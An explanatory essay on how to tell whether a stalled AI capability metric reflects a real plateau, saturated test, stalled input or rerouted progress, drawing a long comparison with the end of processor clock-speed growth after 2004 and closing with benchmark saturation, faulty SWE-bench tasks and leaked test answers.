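# Telling a true plateau from progress that has moved: how to read a stalled AI capability metric

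## What a stalled metric can mean

A headline metric is the single number by which people commonly judge a field's progress, such as clock speed for processors or a benchmark score for artificial intelligence. When the number stops rising, sometimes after years of gains, the flat stretch is a plateau, whatever its cause. Anyone who relied on the number then has to decide what to believe about the capability behind it. Taking every plateau for the end of progress leaves people unprepared for the next generation of systems, while explaining every plateau away leads them to keep forecasting gains that do not arrive.

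There are four explanations to keep apart.

The test may have become too easy to measure further progress. Once the best systems answer nearly every question correctly, scores can barely rise even as the capability grows.

A metric may stall because an input has stopped growing. AI performance has risen with the amount of computation developers use for training. If they stop increasing that amount, because chips are scarce or a large training run went wrong, the score can level off even though another tenfold increase would still have raised it.

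Returns may have fallen, meaning that developers keep adding the input but each addition yields less improvement than the one before. People who say a technology has hit a wall usually mean this.

The gains may instead have moved to a different axis of progress, which is another input or design choice that can raise capability. Such rerouted progress continues outside the headline metric. For example, processor clock speed stopped rising after about 2004, but computing kept improving.

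More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A developer who cannot make training runs any larger has a strong reason to look for gains elsewhere, so progress tends to shift when an input stops growing.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

Most frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, are large language models. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

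Building such a model starts with pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer begins with a network whose weights are random. The network assigns a probability to each next token in a long sequence of text. The developer computes a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the real sequence, and adjusts the weights to make that sequence more likely. Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of text and code.

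*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The average over all the tokens in a text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the same average is the number of bits per token to which the model could compress the text. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most other methods as ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

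After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a usable one, and reinforcement learning (RL) is now a large part of that stage. In RL, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn from RL to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training at all. A Swedish news report summarizing Kaplan's essay, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), says that large-scale RL brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

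Inference-time compute is the computation a finished model uses each time someone runs it, and evaluators often count it in tokens. Using more of it became an important way to make progress when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki dates the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in this method to mid-2023. He describes the training as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, the written intermediate steps toward an answer.

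The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries or other agents to work with. Raschka calls it the "harness" and says that pretraining equips the model with knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Running one also requires a protocol that specifies which tools the model gets, how many times it may submit an answer, and the most tokens it may use on one attempt (its token budget). Published scores often include little detail about these choices.

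### A metric is one slice of performance

Performance on some kind of task depends on all of these inputs, so one can write it as

P = f(C, A, I, S)

where C is training compute, A stands for the algorithms and data used in training, I is inference-time compute and S is the scaffold. A benchmark with a fixed protocol yields a slice through this function. The evaluator sets I and S to constant values, I₀ and S₀, and records f(C, A, I₀, S₀) as new models come out. Pretraining loss is a narrower slice. It involves no extended work on a task and no scaffold, and the parts of C and A that belong to post-training drop out as well.

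For small changes in the inputs, the change in performance is roughly

ΔP ≈ (∂f/∂C)ΔC + (∂f/∂A)ΔA + (∂f/∂I)ΔI + (∂f/∂S)ΔS

Each term multiplies the growth of one input by how strongly performance responds to that input. If training compute has stopped growing, ΔC is zero. If its returns have fallen, ΔC is large and ∂f/∂C is close to zero. If progress has been rerouted, the sum is still positive, but the positive terms are ones that the slice leaves out. If the test has no room left, the problem is the test itself, because the score is a function of P that flattens near the top of the scale.

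The formula treats the inputs as separate, but in practice they interact. A new training method may do little for a model's short answers but greatly improve what it achieves when given a long time to work. An invented example shows how this affects a headline metric. Four models come out a year apart, and an evaluator runs each on the same test at two token budgets.

| Invented model | Score at 1 million tokens | Score at 10 million tokens |
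|---|---|---|
| A (year 1) | 40 | 45 |
| B (year 2) | 41 | 52 |
| C (year 3) | 40 | 58 |
| D (year 4) | 41 | 65 |

If the standard protocol allows 1 million tokens, the headline metric has been flat for three years, even though the score at 10 million tokens rose by 20 points over the same period. The plateau is real for a user who can afford only 1 million tokens, but a forecaster who wants to know what a well-funded laboratory could do should look at the score at 10 million.

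A fixed token budget can hide progress, though how much it hides varies widely from test to test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with token budgets far above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sample held only twelve problems and the models differed widely. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

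Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays constant. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from results on many benchmarks, as a linear function of loss and release date. In the fit, a model released one year later scored 6.9 ECI points higher at equal loss. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace remained with loss held constant. Release date stands in for everything that improved over those months, so the estimate cannot separate better post-training from longer reasoning. Ivanov is also unsure whether it applies to the closed models of the leading laboratories.

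For OpenAI, one of those laboratories, comparing pretraining loss with capability scores suggests that models kept improving while the loss barely fell. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, which fits the common claim that pretraining had stalled. Yet Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at 147 in April 2025 and its GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 that December. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

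Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, have proposed a mechanism similar to the one in the invented table. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark results while loss hardly changes. Techkoll reports that METR offers this as a possible explanation, in a research note that received less review than its full reports.

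### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations look alike on a chart of the headline metric over time. An evaluator can distinguish them by changing the inputs that the metric holds constant.

If a test is saturated, more tokens and better tools will leave the leading models close to the top of the scale, but a harder test will separate them. The level of the score therefore matters as much as its flatness. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack scored by 32 milestones, on which both the oldest and the newest of five models stopped gaining from extra tokens, probably for opposite reasons. The older model, Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the milestones. Some kinds of test should also saturate sooner than others. Current training methods generally improve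 easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, as Pachocki observes in *An Alien Mind*, and most benchmarks test the easily measured ones.

If a metric has stalled because an input such as training compute stopped growing, plotting the scores against that input instead of time should put them back on the old trend, with the recent models bunched at one point. The next larger run should then land further along the same curve. Raschka asks for this kind of plot of OpenAI's loss figures, with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without one, outsiders have to guess. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes as the hypothesis to beat that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. gw does not claim to know that this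 is true. Another test is to give old and new models a larger token budget at inference time. If training has stood still and nothing else has changed, they should gain about equally.

Falling returns would appear as a bend in that same plot, where the score stops rising with training compute even though the test still has room for higher scores. The newer models should also score close to the older ones at every token budget and with every scaffold. A single disappointing model is weak evidence of falling returns. Large training runs are experiments, and Pachocki admits that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI. A run that failed for a mundane reason can look like diminishing returns until somebody repeats it. A bend would also show falling returns only to training compute, not to inference-time compute or tools.

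If progress has been rerouted, models that tie under the standard protocol should separate under a more generous one. The important comparison is between generations. In the invented table, model A gains 5 points from the larger budget and model D gains 24. If every model had gained 20, the right-hand column would be as flat as the left, and the result would show only that extra tokens raise scores equally for every generation.

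A positive result here is stronger evidence than a negative one. If newer models pull ahead at a larger budget, that shows the fixed-budget score missed something, but if they don't, the cause may be either a real limit or poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not bring out the models' best performance. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps, timeouts and bad handling of long contexts can all produce a flat curve, and they do not treat weak gains in their own experiments as proof that a different set-up would do no better.

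These predictions suggest that the evaluator should first check whether the test leaves room for higher scores, because without it no gain can show up. If there is room, the next step is to rerun old and new models with more inference-time compute, which requires no new training. Third, the evaluator should change tools and scaffolds one at a time, keeping the model fixed, to find out whether a gain comes from the model or from the software around it. Fourth, the evaluator should check the cost of each run, since a tenfold token budget can cost about ten times as much, and a score that rises only with spending means something different from one that rises at a constant price. Last, the evaluator should compare results across many tests, since a stall or a gain may be peculiar to one benchmark.

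## The processor case: clock speed stopped and computing did not

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. During each step, its transistors, the electrical switches that make up its circuits, change state and settle. For decades buyers compared computers by clock speed, first in megahertz (millions of steps a second) and later in gigahertz (billions). Clock speed almost stopped rising after about 2004.

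Clock speed had always been an incomplete measure. Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, ran at up to 740 kilohertz. About forty years later, chips ran at a few gigahertz, several thousand times as fast. Yet *CPU DB*, an open database of processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, puts their performance at more than 4 million times that of the 4004. The remaining factor of roughly a thousand came from doing more work in each clock cycle and, later, from putting several processors on one chip.

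### How transistors shrank without overheating

Clock speed could rise for so long because engineers kept making transistors smaller. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave the rules for shrinking them. The engineer starts with a transistor that works well and divides all its dimensions by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate (the electrode that switches the transistor on and off). The engineer also divides the voltages by k and multiplies by k the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. The effect on heat follows in four steps.

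1. Capacitance, C, is the charge a transistor stores per volt. It is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so C falls by k.
2. The time to switch is CV/I, where V is voltage and I is current. All three fall by k, so the delay falls by k and the clock frequency, f, can rise by k.
3. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV²f. It becomes (1/k)(1/k²)(k), which is 1/k².
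4. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. The power per unit of area is k² × 1/k² = 1, the same as before.

*The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a National Research Council committee of US computing experts, gives 1.4 as the usual value of k from one manufacturing generation to the next. Each generation therefore offered twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, depended on this scaling. Without it, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt, as Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out.

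Dennard's team tested the rules with k = 5, using insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they scaled the smaller device's voltages and currents by five, its measured curves looked much like those of the larger one. They also found an exception to the rules, which became the main obstacle thirty years later.

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues wrote that anyone designing for room temperature would have to accept this.

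Leakage was negligible for a long time, while threshold voltages were around 800 millivolts. Each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies leakage by about ten, so going from 800 to 400 would raise it ten-thousandfold. Chip generations are named after a nominal feature size, and smaller is newer. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage was adding noticeably to the whole chip's power, and manufacturers almost stopped lowering voltages. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) puts the start of the slowdown one generation earlier, at 130 nanometres. Refrigerating the chip would reduce leakage, but the National Research Council judged that this would not be worthwhile for most machines.

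Once the voltage is fixed, the arithmetic changes.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor (CV²f) | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |
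| The same, with k = 1.4 | 1 | about 2 | 1.4 |

If the clock keeps rising at a fixed voltage, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation, so a 130-watt chip would reach about 520 watts after two generations. Even if the clock stays the same, the heat rises by 40% when all the new transistors are in use. A designer who wants to use them all within the old power limit has to slow the clock by a factor of 1.4. The alternatives are to make the chip smaller or leave part of it idle.

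Manufacturers had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. Power kept growing even after voltages began to fall, and Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s. They attribute this mainly to clock speed, which doubled in each generation when the rules allowed a factor of only 1.4. Designers got the extra speed by dividing the work into shorter steps, which is called deeper pipelining. One clock step lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of a simple logic gate at the end of the 1980s, and 12 to 25 times by 2003 or 2004. Shortening the steps further added heat and complexity but little performance. Clock speed thus lost two sources of growth within a few years, one because of physical limits and the other because designers had nearly used it up.

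### What happened between 2004 and 2006

Intel sold its first 2-gigahertz chip in August 2001. Sutter (2004) calculated in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that, on the trend up to 2003, Intel's chips should have reached 10 gigahertz by early 2005. At the end of 2004 they were still below 4 gigahertz. Intel had postponed a 4-gigahertz model and then cancelled it that autumn. Processor power consumption, which had grown exponentially for years, levelled off at about 130 watts, which the National Research Council describes as the physical limit of air cooling.

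In May 2004 Intel also cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4, and a related server chip, Jayhawk. A company spokesman, Bill Kircos, told eWeek that Tejas was unnecessary because Intel could now release its dual-core processors, which have two complete processing units (cores) on one piece of silicon, earlier than planned. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to trouble with the power consumption of high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres. IT World Canada reported that Kircos denied any engineering difficulty, but also cited reports that Tejas and Jayhawk used even more power than the hot-running chip they were to replace. The two accounts are compatible, since Intel would have had less reason to hurry its dual-core designs by a year or more if it could still have made a single core much faster without overheating it. In February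 2005 Intel announced that it had finished the first production runs of its dual-core processors and would begin selling them in the second quarter.

Transistor counts kept rising through all this. Intel's Pentium 4 of early 2004 had about 125 million transistors, and its first Core 2 Duo design, in 2006, had 291 million. Across the industry, the density of logic transistors has nearly doubled every two years, on average, since the 90-nanometre generation.

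Programmers had grown used to a "free lunch", in which old programs ran faster on each new processor without being changed. Sutter warned in his March 2005 article in Dr. Dobb's Journal that most of the gains would now go to programs that could divide their work among several cores, and few programs could. On a chip with 100 cores, a program written for one core could use at most a hundredth of the capacity. Sutter and Larus (2005) went further that September. They expected that existing desktop applications would not run much faster in the foreseeable future, and might run slightly slower, as manufacturers simplified the cores and lowered their clocks.

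### Three curves that had moved together

Until 2004, clock speed, the speed of a single program and the number of transistors all rose together, so it made little difference which one people quoted. After that they diverged. The evidence on program speed comes mostly from SPEC, an industry body that has published benchmark results since 1989. Its SPECint series times real programs that work mainly with whole numbers, and analysts use it to track single-thread performance, the speed of a program running on one core.

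*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, a 2012 analysis, puts results from three versions of the benchmark on a common scale. These are some of the mainstream chips it covers.

| Available from | Processor | Clock speed (MHz) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3,200 | 8.1 |
| June 2005 | AMD Athlon 64 FX-57 | 2,800 | 10.5 |
| July 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1,867 | 11.4 |
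| May 2009 | Intel Core 2 Duo E7600 | 3,066 | 21.8 |
| June 2011 | Intel Pentium G850 | 2,900 | 31.7 |

The Core 2 Duo of 2006 had a clock speed 42% lower than the Pentium 4's but scored 41% higher on single-threaded work. By 2011 the score had nearly quadrupled, again at a lower clock speed, so someone who followed only megahertz would have recorded a decline.

Growth in single-thread performance did slow, though published estimates of how much vary widely. The analysis from 2012 finds growth of 21% a year from 2004, after about 52% a year between 1996 and 2004. It also quotes Bill Dally of the chip designer Nvidia, who had predicted 19% and later put the actual figure nearer 5%. The National Research Council reported a doubling per decade, or about 7% a year.

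Much of the disagreement comes from what people measured. The graph behind the National Research Council's figure measures performance by clock rate, which had stalled, so it leaves out gains in work per step. The 21% comes from running programs. That estimate also has weaknesses, because the trend line for mainstream chips was drawn by eye and many SPEC entrants used compilers that automatically spread the work over several cores. To correct for the compilers' effect, the analysis drops the six component tests that seemed to benefit most. Leaving them in raises the later scores by at most 25%, far too little to turn 5% a year into 21%.

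The growth rate also depends on the years measured. Thompson (2020) gives annual growth of 52% for 1994 to 2003, 23% for 2003 to 2011, 12% for 2011 to 2015 and 4% for 2015 to 2018. The 23% is close to the 21%, while the 4% supports the pessimists. An average over the period after 2004 would hide the continuing decline.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of chip. In 2020 Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* calculated gains of about 9% a year for Intel's desktop line and about 31% for the processors in Apple's phones, which had started from a lower level and were catching up. The same essay compares a 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 with a 5-gigahertz Intel i9 on another benchmark, Geekbench. The i9 scored 9.2 times higher on one core, though its clock was only 1.6 times as fast. Designers achieved the rest of the gain by having the processor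 carry out several instructions in each clock cycle, predict which instructions will come next and keep more data nearby. Some of these gains have limits, since predictions of the next instruction cannot exceed 100% accuracy.

More recent SPEC results are still rising. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* examined 9,161 results, up to 2024, from the 2017 version of the integer benchmark. A straight line fits them, with a gain of about 1.1 points a year, so percentage growth shrinks as scores go up. In a model that also accounts for processor family, the full range of clock speeds in the data, from 1.7 to 4.7 gigahertz, changes the score by only about 22%, while a similar relative range of memory bandwidth (how fast data can reach the processor) changes it by a factor of two. Newer machines tend to have both faster memory and better cores, so some of the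 effect attributed to memory may come from other improvements. Even so, by this period clock speed was a poor guide to which computer would finish a job first.

### What more cores gave and withheld

Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. The National Research Council cites Intel data from the i486 to the Pentium 4 in which, after allowing for better manufacturing, power consumption grew in proportion to performance^1.73. Built with the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as an i486 and use 23 times the power, so each instruction would use about four times the energy. By the same relationship, a core with half the performance would need about 30% of the power. Two such cores would match the original's output on about 60% of its power if the work divided evenly between them.

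Often it does not. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had pointed out the difficulty in 1967. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, then n cores speed it up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core and 90% of its work can run in parallel. On 16 cores, the serial part still takes 10 seconds and the parallel part takes 90/16, or about 5.6 seconds. The total is 15.6 seconds, so the program runs 6.4 times faster, not 16 times. With 64 cores the speed-up is 8.8, and no number of cores can bring it to 10, because the serial part always takes 10 seconds. If only half of the program can run in parallel, 16 cores do not even double its speed.

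The formula is optimistic because it leaves out the overhead of dividing the work. Real cores have to coordinate, and they share a connection to memory. Sutter also expected many programmers to struggle with programs that do several things at once, because the errors are subtle and may appear only on a customer's machine. Six years later the National Research Council reported that developers could keep two or even four cores busy by running separate tasks on them, but for the most part had not split up individual tasks. In 2020, as Nintil noted, the main engine that runs web-page programs in Google's Chrome browser still used a single thread, so extra cores did little to speed up a slow web page.

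Amdahl's law applies to a single job of fixed size, but many users have many separate jobs. A web server can spread thousands of requests across its cores, with almost no work that must be done in sequence. Scientists can use extra cores to run a finer simulation in the same time. On Geekbench, the i9 scored 44 times as high as the Pentium 4 when using all its cores, and 9.2 times as high when using one. Whether computing sped up or slowed down after 2004 therefore depended on what people used it for.

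### Dark silicon and the turn to specialised chips

Adding cores only postpones the heat problem. Because voltage is nearly fixed, each generation packs in transistors faster than it reduces the power each one uses. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how soon this would matter. They combined projections of transistor improvement with measurements from more than 150 processors, which showed how much power and area a core needs at each level of performance. They also modelled how fast parallel programs could run on many such cores. The designs included ordinary processors and chips organised like graphics processors.

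"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) forecast that 21% of a chip of fixed size would have to stay switched off, or "dark", for lack of power at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. It also forecast that common parallel programs would run 7.9 times faster on average by 2024, compared with 32 times faster if performance had doubled in each of five generations.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion the same year. It expected power to limit even multicore systems within a decade, because simplifying the cores could cut the energy per instruction by a factor of about 10 at most.

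Energy efficiency in large machines rose faster than these forecasts might suggest. New Space Economy's *The long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026) reports that the work done per unit of energy by high-performance computers doubled about every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 50 in thirteen years. This is only loosely comparable with the factor of 7.9, because supercomputers run work that divides unusually well and many now rely on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips have thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Their original purpose was drawing images, but they also suit physics simulations and neural network training.

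According to Nvidia's specifications, its Tesla M2090 of 2011 could do 1.3 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, using 225 watts. The H100 of 2022 does about 67 trillion, using up to 700 watts. The H100 is about 50 times as fast but does only about 16 times the work per watt, because part of the speedup came from drawing more power and removing more heat. The H100 also has units for neural networks, which tolerate less precise arithmetic. These units multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers and reach nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second.

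None of this refutes the 2011 forecast, which was about ordinary parallel programs on a chip of fixed size and power. Designers made much of their progress by changing what the forecast held constant. They let chips use more power, accepted less precise numbers and built hardware for one kind of work.

Specialisation also gave them a use for silicon that they could not power all at once, because a chip can carry many different units and switch on only those that the current task needs. Horowitz and colleagues described this option in 2005 and noted that mobile-phone chips already worked that way. In data reproduced by the National Research Council, single-application designs used roughly a thousandth of the energy that general-purpose processors of similar manufacturing technology used for the same work. Custom circuits save energy because they do only what the task requires and pass each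 result straight to the next unit instead of storing it in a large memory and fetching it back. One proposed climate-modelling supercomputer would have needed 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with general-purpose processors.

Custom chips had been rare because they were expensive to design, at $20 million to $50 million each around 2011, and because ordinary processors soon caught up with them. Thompson estimates that when the performance per dollar of ordinary processors was growing by 48% a year, a maker had to sell about a million copies of a specialised chip that doubled the speed of a task to justify its cost. At 8% a year, the maker needs to sell about 81,000. The slowdown in ordinary processors therefore made it more worthwhile to invest in other kinds of improvement, and was one cause of the progress that followed in those areas.

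### What an observer in 2005 could have checked

In the summer of 2005, an observer could already see that processors were improving without higher clock speeds. The simplest check was to run the same program on two chips. The June 2005 Athlon 64 had a slower clock than the 2004 Pentium 4 but scored 30% higher on single-threaded work.

Older data show the same pattern. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004) used SPEC's integer results to show that performance grew by 41% a year from 1996 to 2004, down from more than 50% in the decade before, with signs of a further decline. Clock frequency grew by 29% a year over the same period, so part of the growth in performance was already coming from something other than the clock. The 2012 analysis gives a higher figure of 52% for performance growth in the same years, so even the old trend was less certain than its popular version.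 But in both sources, programs sped up faster than clocks.

The cause of the stall was also public. Anyone could plot supply voltage against feature size and see the line flatten from 130 nanometres, and the physics behind it had been in print since 1974. This was good evidence that clock speeds would not start climbing again after a bad year or two. In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues published both the explanation and the likely ways forward, which were parallel units, specialised hardware and putting more of the system on one chip. Transistor counts were still rising, so designers would have the transistors these approaches needed.

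It was much harder to judge how far the new axis would go, and informed people were often too pessimistic. Sutter and Larus expected desktop programs to gain little speed, yet mainstream single-thread performance rose about 4.6 times between 2004 and 2012. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that it would be "game over" for growth in computing performance unless parallel programming succeeded, and it found no convincing general method for such programming. GPUs got around part of the problem because the parallel work in graphics and neural networks is easy to identify, and a few specialists could write the software that everyone else used. An observer in 2005 could not have predicted this from transistor counts, which showed that a resource was still growing but not whether anyone could turn it into useful work.

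### Where the comparison with AI is weak

People who expect AI to keep improving past a plateau often cite processors. The case proves that a headline metric can stop rising for good while the technology keeps improving, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any particular AI plateau is of this kind.

Clock speed ran into a limit that engineers understood. They could write down the equation for leakage, measure the voltage at which it became intolerable and predict that clock speeds would stay low. They were right, as the i9 of 2019 was only 1.6 times as fast in gigahertz as a Pentium 4 from 2004. There is no comparable calculation for pretraining language models. Pretraining loss must have a floor, since no model can predict human writing perfectly, but nobody knows its value precisely enough to say that a model has reached it when loss stays flat for a year. When OpenAI's loss barely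 moved for several years, outsiders could only guess why.

Clock speed is also a different kind of metric from a score on a benchmark of useful tasks. It describes how a processor works, and users care about it only because it helps programs finish sooner. Its nearest counterpart in AI is pretraining loss, which also describes one ingredient of a finished system. A score on a benchmark of useful tasks is closer to SPECint. If such a score goes flat under generous conditions and with room left on the test, the history of clock speed is not a reason to dismiss the plateau, because scores on real programs kept rising after clock speed stopped.

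Single-thread performance rose more slowly, though, which mattered to anyone who depended on serial programs. Had it kept its pace of 1996 to 2004, it would have grown 28-fold in the next eight years. It grew 4.6-fold, so those programs ran at about a sixth of the speed their owners had reason to expect. More cores and GPUs could not make up the difference. The same could happen to AI users whose tasks need one quick answer, if most of the gains go to models that work for hours with many tools. We also can't predict from processors how long progress along a new axis in AI will last.

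## First check: has the test run out of room?

A clock speed has no built-in maximum, but a benchmark score usually stops at 100%.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that most non-experts get wrong, ran out of room in 2026. In April Anthropic reported a score of 94.55% for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 94.1% in June, a drop of less than one question. But Mythos 5 did much better than its predecessor on harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos 5, reports a rise from 29.6% to 46.1% on the hard problems of a biology benchmark and from 68.7% to 78.5% on questions drawn from new mathematics papers. Anthropic called GPQA Diamond saturated and said it would stop reporting scores on it for future models.

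Percentage points also become misleading well before scores reach the limit. If each generation of models halves the errors of the one before, scores go from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The curve flattens even though each generation removes the same share of the remaining errors.

### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys or grading that rejects correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark with this problem. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fix to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had already screened the tasks in 2024,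 when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and gave each one to at least six engineers. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task is to make diagrams take account of type hints in the code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. Another 26 tasks had tests for features missing from the description, and the remaining seven had assorted faults.

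If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading models would have had less than 3 points of room left, not 19. In March, the top five coding models were also within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, while their reasoning scores spanned 9.1 points, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026).

A month later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones, so the ceiling of 83.6% was too low. OpenAI had described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but a strong model can sometimes guess what a project's maintainers would have done, or it may have already seen the answer.

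### Leaked answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which AI developers also use as training data. To check for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that the software had gained such a parameter around that version.

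Leaked test questions can make scores plateau early. Models trained on the same public pages get the same questions right whatever their skill, which leaves fewer questions that can show later improvements. Leaks can also produce a false rise, when a new model has simply memorised more than the last one.

To see whether memorisation explained the jump to 93.9%, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare every solution with the original repair and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. It then removed the suspect tasks and rescored the models, using a range of cut-offs. Mythos Preview kept a large lead at all of them. At a cut-off that removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, its margin over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of three versions of SWE-bench. But when Anthropic put the suspect tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's held steady,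 which suggests that it had memorised some of the harder ones. Anthropic also saw gains on private tests that were in no model's training data. Most of the improvement was probably real, though 93.9% may overstate how often the model would repair code it had never seen.

Rewriting the questions is a more direct check. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about reading scientific charts. It altered 100 of the questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memorization had helped them little. For MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images, Anthropic could not write enough equivalent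 questions, so it left the results out.

Outsiders cannot search a developer's training data, but they can look for signs of leaked answers by comparing scores on two tests. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, predicted each model's score on the 2025 questions of AIME, a school mathematics contest, from its score on an older benchmark, MATH-500. They then checked whether models released after the contest did better than predicted, as they would if its answers had leaked into their training. Across 90 results there was a small shift in that direction, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The method would miss a leak that raised both scores together.

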